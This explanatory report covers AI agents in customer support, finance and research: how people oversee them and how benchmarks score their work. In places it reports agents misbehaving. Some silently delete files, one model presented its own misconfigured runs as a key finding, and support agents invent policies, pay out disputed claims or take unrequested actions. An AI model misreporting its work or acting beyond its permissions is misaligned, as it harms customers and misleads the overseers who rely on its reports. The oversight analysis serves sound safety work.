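# AI agents in customer support, finance and research, and the human oversight they need

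## What AI agents are and what it means to oversee one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools as well as writing text. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as searching the web, looking up a customer, issuing a refund or placing an order with a stockbroker, and each use of one is a tool call. Companies use agents to answer customers and prepare financial work. Private investors let them analyse and sometimes trade their savings, and office workers use them to search the web and write reports. An agent that goes wrong can give a bad answer, as a chatbot can, but it can also pay out money or sell shares. Whoever deploys one therefore has to decide in advance who can stop it, and at what point.

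Definitions of an AI agent differ slightly. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's technology and media regulator, agents usually have some capacity to plan, decide and act over multiple steps towards a goal set by a user. Most current agents run on large language models, programs that have learned to produce language by training on huge amounts of text. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, emphasizes that the model in an agent works out how to reach the goal instead of following a fixed script. By that definition, a phone menu that issues refunds according to fixed rules is not an agent, even though it moves money.

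### One cycle, three cases

An agent works in a loop. It receives a goal, drafts a plan, makes a tool call, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step. The loop ends when the agent delivers an answer, completes an action or stops to ask a person. Three invented cases illustrate this.

A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent's goal is to settle the request under the shop's refund policy, and it plans to find the order, check the policy, and pay or refuse. The first tool call finds two kettles in the order, so the agent changes its plan and asks which one was cracked. After the customer replies, the agent retrieves the policy, finds that damaged goods can be refunded within 30 days, and calls the refund function. When the payment system confirms the refund, the agent writes to the customer.

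An investor with £100,000 wants 60% of it in shares and 40% in bonds, but share prices have risen and the split is now 70/30. The agent reads the holdings and current prices and calculates that it needs to move £10,000 from shares to bonds. It places the sell order first. The price slips while the order goes through, so the sale brings in only £9,940, and the agent reduces the bond order to that amount before placing it.

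A manager asks an agent for a report on the European heat pump market. The agent splits the question into parts, searches for each, opens the pages that look useful and takes notes. Two pages give different sales figures for the same year. The agent searches again and finds that one figure counts units shipped and the other counts units installed. It chooses one figure and writes the report with citations.

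| Case | What the agent reads | What it can change | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | The customer's message, the order record, the refund policy | The shop's money and records | The shop, if it pays too much; the customer, if the agent wrongly refuses |
| Rebalancing | Holdings, prices, the investor's instructions | The investor's holdings, and possibly the tax bill | The investor |
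| Market report | Web pages and databases | Only the report itself | Whoever acts on the report, and any company it describes wrongly |

The same language model could drive all three agents. Anthropic describes an agent as having four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the files and systems the agent can reach). A company can exercise control through each part. The refund agent's harness might include an instruction to flag any claim above £100, and its refund tool might reject any sum larger than the price paid.

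IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, its freedom to choose how to do them. The market-report agent has a lot of autonomy and a tiny action-space. A refund agent that follows a strict procedure has little autonomy, yet it can spend the company's money. An agent's action-space tends to widen in stages, and the risk grows at each stage. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* describes how Furnished Finder, a rental-listing company, started with an assistant that answers questions and is now considering letting it open customers' accounts and then change them, for instance by updating a listing's calendar.

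Each step builds on earlier results, so a mistake in one step affects those that follow. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much stock or too little. In the heat-pump report, a wrong sales figure from the first search would distort the growth rate and then the forecast, and the finished text would not show where the error came from. An agent can also reach its objective by inappropriate means. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, advises firms to assess whether an agent's actions were appropriate as well as whether it reached its objective. A refund agent that pays the right amount after browsing through other customers' accounts would fail that assessment.

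### Why coding is the easier case

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how its customers use agents, draws on almost one million tool calls. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

Programming is unusually well suited to supervision. A developer can write tests, which are short programs that run new code on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. Thousands of these can run before any customer sees the product. Version-control software keeps earlier versions of the code, so when a fault slips through, the developer can often restore one of them.

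A support agent's reply has no such buffer, because it reaches the customer as soon as the agent sends it. A customer who reads that a ticket is refundable may cancel a trip as a result. A trade goes through in seconds. A false claim in a market report can go unnoticed for weeks, until someone has based a budget on it. The output is also harder to check. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Someone who needs the report probably can't tell at a glance whether its heat-pump forecast is sound.

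Coding is not always easier to check than other work. Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests, and took an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. The paper also lists agents that silently edit or delete files. Restoring old code does not bring back a deleted customer database or recall leaked data. And some work outside software is easy to check. A few lines of ordinary code can confirm that a refund does not exceed the purchase price, or that a portfolio is split 60/40. Oversight is easier when faults can be found with little effort before anyone relies on the work, which is more often the case in coding than in customer service or finance.

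### Before, during and after the action

People can exercise control over an agent before it acts, while it acts or afterwards.

People can control an agent beforehand through limits and approvals. Limits fix which tools the agent has, which records it may open, how much it may spend, and when it must pass a case to a person (escalation). A company sets them once and they apply to every case. An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person allows the next action, which takes someone's attention each time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that only the steps that depend on the held action should wait, and that the system should check those steps against current data once the person has decided. Under this approach, the agent can keep comparing bond funds while the investor considers the sale of shares, but it must wait for approval and check prices again before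 placing the bond order.

While an agent is acting, a person monitors it and can take over, for example by joining a customer's chat or halting a series of trades. This is difficult when the agent acts quickly. The rebalancing agent may finish both orders before anyone has read the first line of its log.

Control after an agent has acted means audit and correction. Staff read finished cases, fix what mistakes they can and change the agent's limits for future cases. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a three-month study in which tutors read students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. Such feedback can improve later answers, but a student may already have learned the wrong thing from an earlier one.

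Researchers disagree about how much weight each of these should carry. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue for shifting effort to the time before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she is in effect handling the mail herself. If she only reviews general patterns once a month, she learns of a breach of confidence after the harm is done. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect what the agent did and revise what she wrote. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, argue that someone has to judge the agent's conduct while it runs, because agents are built for flexibility and nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions they might take. Yet they also report that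 agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it.

Both papers argue from earlier research, and neither tests its proposal on working agents. Their positions are also closer than they look, because Baum and colleagues keep live intervention for cases that meet an escalation condition. This works only if those conditions catch unforeseen cases, which Mitchell and colleagues doubt.

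### In the loop and on the loop

Company policies and regulation often use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A human in the loop must approve or complete the agent's work before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the agent acts without prior approval, and can step in. The FSB draft illustrates the first with the approval of a health insurance claim, and the second with a chatbot that handles routine enquiries and alerts staff when a customer sounds frustrated.

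*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if there is no output without them, and on the loop if the process runs anyway but they can intervene. Suppose one shop holds each refund until a clerk clicks "approve", and another pays after ten minutes unless the clerk clicks "block". The two screens could look almost identical, but while the clerk is at lunch, the first shop pays no refunds and the second pays each one when its ten minutes are up.

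Being in the loop does not require watching the agent work. An editor who must sign off the heat-pump report before it goes to a client is in the loop, even if the agent finished the night before, because the report has no effect until the editor releases it. One person can also hold several positions at once. A support manager might approve large refunds, keep an eye on live chats and set the spending limits, and would need different information for each task. (Baum and Laux count the setting of limits and the later reading of logs as forms of "on the loop" too; the usual meaning is the narrower one, a person watching while the agent acts.)

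Neither phrase guarantees that anyone will catch an error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single tool call. Our investor may approve "sell £10,000 of shares, buy bonds" and never see that the order names the wrong fund. If the agent asked for approval of every call, the investor could see the fund's name, but Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. For this reason, its coding agent, Claude Code, can present a whole plan for approval instead.

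Programmers have moved from approving each of an agent's actions towards letting it run and interrupting when needed. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the figures do not show how many errors the interruptions caught or missed, and the product's default settings steer beginners towards approving each action. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work requires the same expertise as doing it.

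### Reversible and irreversible actions

Whether it is enough to review an agent's action afterwards depends largely on whether someone can still undo it. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily move a meeting it put on the wrong day, with one that emails people outside the company, which can't easily take a message back. Actions that create obligations, such as signing a contract or making a sale, are also hard to undo.

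Many actions can be only partly undone, and how easily they can be undone changes with time. The shop can cancel a mistaken refund while the payment is pending, but a week later it has to ask the customer for the money. The investor can buy back shares that the agent should not have sold, but has to pay the new price and may owe tax on the sale. The manager can correct the heat-pump report in a minute, but can't as quickly undo the factory lease that the company signed after reading it.

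Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, has built its oversight around this property. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a selection of those cases every two weeks. For partly reversible work, such as correcting the links between two business systems, an engineer must approve the fix first. The agent does not handle security changes or software releases.

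Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and found some sign of a human in the loop in 73%. Both figures come from a Claude model that classified each call separately, and manual checks showed that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the calls were also for programming, where actions are easiest to undo. Counting individual calls also misses gradual harm. Baum and colleagues warn that a long series of small actions, each with little at stake, can have a severe combined effect.

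Financial regulators have moved towards sorting agents' actions by risk. The FSB's final guidance, published in October 2026, now tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped the June draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

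## How much paid work outside software agents can do

An agent is worth supervising only if it produces work that somebody can use. Outside programming, researchers measure this in four main ways, and the same piece of work can pass one test and fail another. Suppose an agent draws a bathroom floor plan. An architect comparing it with a colleague's plan, without knowing which is which, might prefer the agent's. The client might still refuse to pay because one wall is the wrong length. An architecture firm might reject the plan because it ignores the firm's drawing conventions. Usage data would show only that someone asked an agent for a floor plan.

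### Blind comparison with professionals' work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known blind comparison of AI models with professionals. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their typical work, such as writing a legal memo or building a spreadsheet. Graders from the same occupation compare unlabelled work from a model and a professional, and decide which is better or whether the two are equally good. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

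The best models were already approaching the experts' quality in 2025. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. Its newest large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is clear progress, but employers can't tell from a gain between versions how often a professional's work would still have been better.

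A blind comparison of finished documents also leaves out much of a job, such as finding out what a client wants or noticing that the brief is wrong. Rare but serious errors hardly affect the score. An agent that writes a better legal memo than a lawyer 19 times out of 20 wins 95% of the comparisons, even if the twentieth memo cites a case that doesn't exist. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that IBTimes UK also describes, addresses this by giving any submission with a material factual error a zero on its main measure.

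Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing occupations by their share of GDP. They argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a top model such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a test should concentrate on the fields where such models will matter most. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. This is sensible for tracking the best models, but GDPval's broader sample is the better guide to how much of the economy's paid work agents can do.

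### Freelance projects a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, made up of whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One project requires a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a bathroom, based on a scanned plan, site photos and measurements. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

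The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed the index with the data company Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those that a paid professional delivered. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators stand in for clients, and nobody pays for the agent's version.

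The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports the latest scores, from mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects it was tested on, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The evaluators could test Fable 5 on only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but even if it had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%. When the index began in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so a current agent would probably do better than 16%.

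Those scores depend on human judges. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it got from humans, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect the geometry, and agents are still poor at operating such programs. This is a reason to be careful with any test that replaces human graders with an AI model, including OpenAI's automated grading service for GDPval's public tasks.

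The same weakness probably makes the index a harsh test of agents in general. Much of the work involves design, video or 3D software, so a 16% success rate is weak evidence of how well agents handle insurance claims or tax memos. A nearly finished project also counts as a failure, even if a freelancer could finish the rest in an hour.

The automation rate gives a rough estimate of what an agent is worth to a client. Suppose the client tries the agent first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. At a success rate of 16.1%, the client avoids a $600 fee about one time in six, which saves about $97 per project on average. Trying the agent saves money overall only if running it and judging its work cost less than $97. If the agent succeeds mostly on the cheaper projects, the limit is lower.

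### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch then graded the work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee.

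Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

These results are compatible because the percentage is the share of rubric items met, while meeting the standard requires meeting all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. If every task had 20 items and a model met 13 of them each time, its average would be 65%, but it would complete no task to the required standard. A model that met each item 82% of the time, independently of the others, would still meet all 20 in only about 2% of attempts.

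A score of 65% could still leave an employee with more than a third of the work because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the models may be meeting the easier rubric items. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The report may well have met the rubric items for structure and presentation, but an employee would have to find the faulty setting, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

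Another test, AA-Briefcase from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, shows the same gap between partial credit and finished work. It gives models projects that would take weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts as source material. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

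Epoch's choice of tasks makes the result look a little worse than it is. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task in October because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always show models failing. The result also depends on Epoch's strict standard. Hong found that two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

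The 17-point gap is surprising because GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. But models with different strengths can get the same number. Lee broke down the scores of the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1, because of a record 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, with 164 against 167.

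A strong mathematics score raises a model's score on the index, but mathematical skill does little to make the main finding of a research report easy to spot. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them, as Hong and colleagues note. Epoch's own tasks often call for judgement. Models did best on well-defined work such as data analysis and worst on open-ended work such as interpreting results. In one design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

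This probably explains most of the difference, but Epoch's test is also small. With so few tasks, all from one organisation, a couple of bad attempts can move a model's average by several points. Other tests of professional work rank the two models the other way round. On Agents' Last Exam, which gives partial credit on multi-step assignments, IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task. A company that needs legal research could reasonably choose a different model from the one that scored higher on Epoch's test.

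### What companies hand over to agents

Data on actual use shows what companies trust agents to do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in live or pilot use. Much of this use was outside software companies. Of the 69 systems whose builders named a field, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some systems counted in more than one field. One team's agents prepare requests for insurers to approve treatment, work clinicians would otherwise do. Another team's agents help sales staff with customer care.

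The builders limited how much these agents could do on their own. In 68% of the systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A refund for a cracked kettle would fit within that limit, but a long market report might not. Company employees were the main users of 52% of the systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Interviewees said they often started with employees because mistakes matter less inside the company and someone is at hand to catch them. Even when agents served outside customers, an expert usually made the final check.

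Two-thirds of these systems had minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a person to check the result. Interviewees said that such agents were still about ten times faster than people. Only five of the 20 teams needed answers in real time, which mattered most for agents that speak with people by voice.

Pan and colleagues found their respondents largely through their own networks and events, and they caution against treating the percentages as precise estimates for all agents. They collected their data between April and November 2025, so today's agents may run for longer. In programming, Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, but the typical stretch remained about 45 seconds.

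Software accounts for nearly half of all tool calls in Anthropic's data, a much larger share than it has in the survey. The survey counts systems, while Anthropic counts individual calls, and a coding agent makes a great many calls because it edits the same files repeatedly. An agent that settles an insurance claim in six calls adds little to the total. Anthropic's data also covers only its own models, so neither study can establish what share of agents' work lies outside software.

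Counting calls rather than tasks also makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are for the people affected. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of calls are irreversible, or one in 125. If an average task took 25 calls, and no task included more than one irreversible call, then one task in five would include an irreversible action. A support agent that ends each case by emailing the customer would take an irreversible action in every task.

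Anthropic also found signs of human involvement less often on harder work, in 67% of calls on complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest ones, such as editing a line of code. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set them harder tasks.

Usage data doesn't measure the quality of the work. Of the survey respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent, but they had built it themselves. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing how different versions performed with real users.

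### What an agent is worth after checking

To work out whether an agent saves money, a company has to subtract the costs that the agent creates from the labour it saves:

net value = labour saved − running costs − checking − rework − cost of missed errors

A hypothetical company enters 1,000 supplier invoices a month into its payment system. A clerk who costs £30 an hour needs ten minutes for each invoice, so the work costs £5,000 a month. An agent can do it for 10p an invoice, or £100 a month, and enters 90% of the invoices correctly. The clerk then spends two minutes checking each entry, which costs £1,000. The clerk catches 80 of the 100 faulty entries and takes 15 minutes to correct each one, which adds £600. The company saves £3,300 a month, minus whatever the 20 missed errors cost.

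The company therefore loses money on the agent if the average missed error costs more than £165. If most missed errors lead to a £50 late-payment fee, the company gains £2,300 a month. If each one sends £250 to the wrong supplier and the money is never recovered, the company loses £1,700 a month.

The company could also skip the check, which would save the £1,000 for checking and the £600 for rework but let all 100 errors through.

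| Average cost of a missed error | Monthly result with checking | Monthly result without checking |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £3,100 gain | £3,900 gain |
| £50 | £2,300 gain | £100 loss |
| £250 | £1,700 loss | £20,100 loss |

Checking is worth the clerk's time once a missed error costs more than £20. Up to £165, the company should use the agent and have the clerk check its work. Above £165, it should leave the invoices to the clerk or find a better check, such as software that compares each bank account number with the supplier's record.

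This calculation assumes the clerk never makes mistakes. If the clerk working alone would have made five equally costly errors a month, the agent adds only 15, and the break-even point rises to £220. The £5,000 is a real saving only if the company has other work for the clerk or pays for fewer hours.

Running costs matter little when an agent replaces expensive people. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed called these costs negligible next to the cost of doctors or senior engineers. Checking the agent's output is the bigger problem in such work. An analyst who has to rebuild a company valuation to check it saves no time, even if the agent's version is right.

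A company also needs to know whether the 90% will hold from one run to the next. AA-AnalystAgent tests calculations from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. It got each of the others wrong at least once, so one successful trial with a company's own data would be weak evidence of reliability.

Greater accuracy helps a great deal if the clerk still checks as well. With an agent that is right 98% of the time, the clerk would catch 16 of the 20 errors, and the company would break even if each missed error cost £945. But a clerk who finds one error in 50 entries, instead of one in ten, may check less carefully. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, the break-even point falls to about £380 per missed error.

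## How a customer-support agent handles a request

Customer support suits agents because customers keep asking the same questions, and the company has usually written down the answers. A support agent takes each request through roughly seven steps. A separate program may handle each step, or one language model may handle most of them in a single conversation.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
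|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | An email address, or a name and postcode | A verified account | The agent opens the wrong customer's account |
| Classify the request | The customer's message | One or more tasks, such as "exchange" | The agent overlooks one of two requests |
| Decide whether the agent may take it | The tasks and the company's limits | A decision to go ahead, refuse or pass the case to a person | The agent takes a case that belongs with a person |
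| Retrieve policy and account data | Company documents and the customer's record | The rules and facts that apply | The agent relies on an outdated policy |
| Answer or act | The rules and facts | A reply, or a change to the account | The agent invents a policy or breaks one |
| Confirm | The planned action, then its result | The customer's agreement | The customer agrees without understanding the consequences |
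| Close and record | The conversation and the tool calls | A closed case and a log | The agent closes the case unsolved |

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests support agents in an invented online shop with a written policy and a set of tools. One customer has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky keys and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home.

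The agent first finds the customer's account by email address, or by name and postcode. The shop's policy requires this even if the customer supplies an account number, and forbids the agent to help with anyone else's account in the same conversation. Names and postcodes are easy to find, so a real shop would need a stronger check before it let an agent pay out money. Identifying a customer can be harder by phone. *τ-voice*, from Sierra, which created τ-bench and also sells support agents, describes a caller on a noisy street whose name the software mishears. The agent has to ask for the spelling, keep track of corrections over several turns and try the login again.

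Next, the agent works out what the customer wants, which here is two exchanges from one order. If a message is vague, agents tend to guess. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at an invented bank, where one customer asks which account pays the highest bonus for referring a friend. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards, although other accounts had referral bonuses too. Assumptions like this, together with inefficient searching, caused about 23% of the failures. Agents also mishandled requests that affect each other. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a customer is disputing a payment, so if an agent files the dispute first, the limit request is refused.

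The agent then has to decide whether to go ahead, refuse or pass the case to a person. The shop allows it to handle exchanges and tells it to transfer a customer only if it can't handle the request itself. τ-bench also includes an invented airline, where even human workers can't change the number of passengers on a booking, so the agent should refuse that request because a transfer would waste the customer's time. Clark reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI in Customer Support Is 'Doing Great'* that many companies have people handle cases of financial hardship and complaints about discrimination.

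To make the exchange, the agent needs to know that the order has arrived, that the new items are in stock and that the shop allows only one exchange per order. Real companies spread such facts across many documents. Shi and colleagues' bank has 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19. With the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off found 28%, so finding the right documents depends heavily on what the agent searches for. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* adds that the best agents search again when the conversation changes, for instance when a customer mentions a medical emergency.

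Better search would solve only part of the problem. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the right documents, the best one still completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. The documents an agent finds may also be out of date. Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, told Clark that an agent working from stale information fails confidently, which is worse than failing visibly.

Once the agent has the rules, it can answer or act. Whether it can break a rule depends partly on whether the company has put the rule in the tool's code or only in the written policy. The shop's exchange tool contains code that rejects an exchange if the order hasn't been delivered or the item is out of stock. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but its tool doesn't check for this, so if the agent fails to apply the rule, the change goes through.

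An agent can also appear to follow a policy without using it. Yao and colleagues removed the policies from the instructions of GPT-4o, then a leading model. Its success rate fell only from 61% to 57% in the shop, but from 33% to 11% at the airline, where the rules are less intuitive. A company can run the same experiment on its own agent. An agent that does as well without the policy is relying on common sense, and will probably fail where the company's rules differ from it. It may also tell customers about rules that don't exist, which can be expensive. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

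Some agents break policy because they believe the customer. In one banking task, the system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims the bank has approved it. Many agents paid out the money without checking. Sierra also found agents that fulfilled the customer's request but took an extra action, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

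The shop's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. This didn't help the customer with the keyboard and the thermostat. The GPT-4o agent proposed exchanging one of the two items, got a yes and made the exchange. The shop's rules then didn't allow a second exchange, which the customer had no way of knowing. Asking for confirmation catches misunderstandings about what the customer wants, but the agent still has to apply the company's rules correctly on its own.

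Finally, the agent closes the case and records what it did. A useful log lists the documents the agent read and the tools it called, so that someone can later check whether it issued a wrong refund because it read an outdated policy or because it misread the right one. If the agent closes a case whenever the customer stops writing, it treats customers who have given up the same as satisfied ones.

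### Answering, looking into an account and changing it

Suppose a customer is waiting for a parcel, and the company widens its agent's powers in stages, as Furnished Finder is considering.

An agent that can only answer questions might explain that delivery usually takes three to five days. It doesn't need to know who the customer is or have access to the company's internal systems. That makes it cheap, but the customer still doesn't know where their parcel is. The main risk is that the agent gets a policy wrong and the customer relies on the answer.

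If the agent has access to the customer's account, it can tell them that their parcel has been at a depot since Tuesday. This answers the customer's question without an employee having to look it up. With this access, the agent also has to identify the customer reliably, because a mistake would reveal someone else's address and purchases.

An agent that can change the account can also redirect the parcel to a neighbour, which may be all the customer needs. But if the agent misidentifies the customer, the goods go to a stranger, and if it misreads a policy, the company loses money. Either error can repeat across thousands of customers before anyone notices.

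A company can grant these powers one tool at a time. τ-bench's shop has six tools that read records and seven that change them. A cautious shop could start with the six that read records, then let the agent cancel orders that haven't shipped, and leave refunds to its staff. But the more tools it withholds, the more cases the agent can look into without being able to finish.

### Testing agents on simulated customers

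τ-bench tests whether an agent can get through the whole process. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent receives the company's policy and tools, and the two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the company's database with the only correct final state, and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information. The agent with the keyboard and the thermostat passes only if the database shows both exchanges.

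A company also needs to know whether the agent will succeed every time, because many customers will have the same problem. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Programmers often use the opposite measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This makes sense if tests can identify the program that works. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, at least one of eight is practically certain to succeed, but that doesn't help a customer whose refund went wrong.

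To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run it *n* times and count the successes, *c*:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If an agent succeeds in three of four runs, both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so pass^2 for this task is 50%.

An overall success rate of 90% doesn't always mean a pass^8 of 43%, because pass^k is an average over tasks. If an agent always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth, its pass^8 is also 90%. On Sierra's banking test, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks at the first attempt, and its pass^4 was 20.6%. If every task had the same 37.4% chance, pass^4 would be only 2%. The agent must therefore be fairly dependable on some tasks and almost always fail on others. A company can find out which requests its agent handles dependably and limit it to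 those.

### What current agents score

The original shop and airline tests have become fairly easy for leading models, which routinely complete more than 80% of the tasks, according to Sierra. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added technical support for phones, where the customer also has to act, for example by changing a setting. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on these tasks.

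In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, which adds phone calls and the bank with its 698 documents. Sierra reports that the best voice agents completed 30% of the tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for agents that handled the same tasks in writing.

Banking tasks remain difficult for agents. When the test launched, the best model completed 25.5% of them. Qwen3.8 Max now leads with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the test, because Artificial Analysis adopted revised tasks and corrected grading in August.

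Artificial Analysis has since replaced the banking test in its overall index with a test of 657 tasks across support, finance, sales and other office work. GPT-6 Astra met every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. Both models now have newer versions.

The banking tasks are deliberately hard. They take more than nine tool calls on average and as many as 33, while many real customers only want to know their balance, so these scores don't mean that agents fail half of a real bank's customers. The scores also don't measure waiting time. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 in one set-up but took roughly nine times as long.

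High scores can also mislead, because a simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still be easier to help than a real one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. Shi and colleagues defend theirs by pointing out that only 4 of 194 conversations contained a customer error serious enough to prevent success. But they concede that their simulated customers don't vary in expertise or write in slang and broken sentences as real people do.

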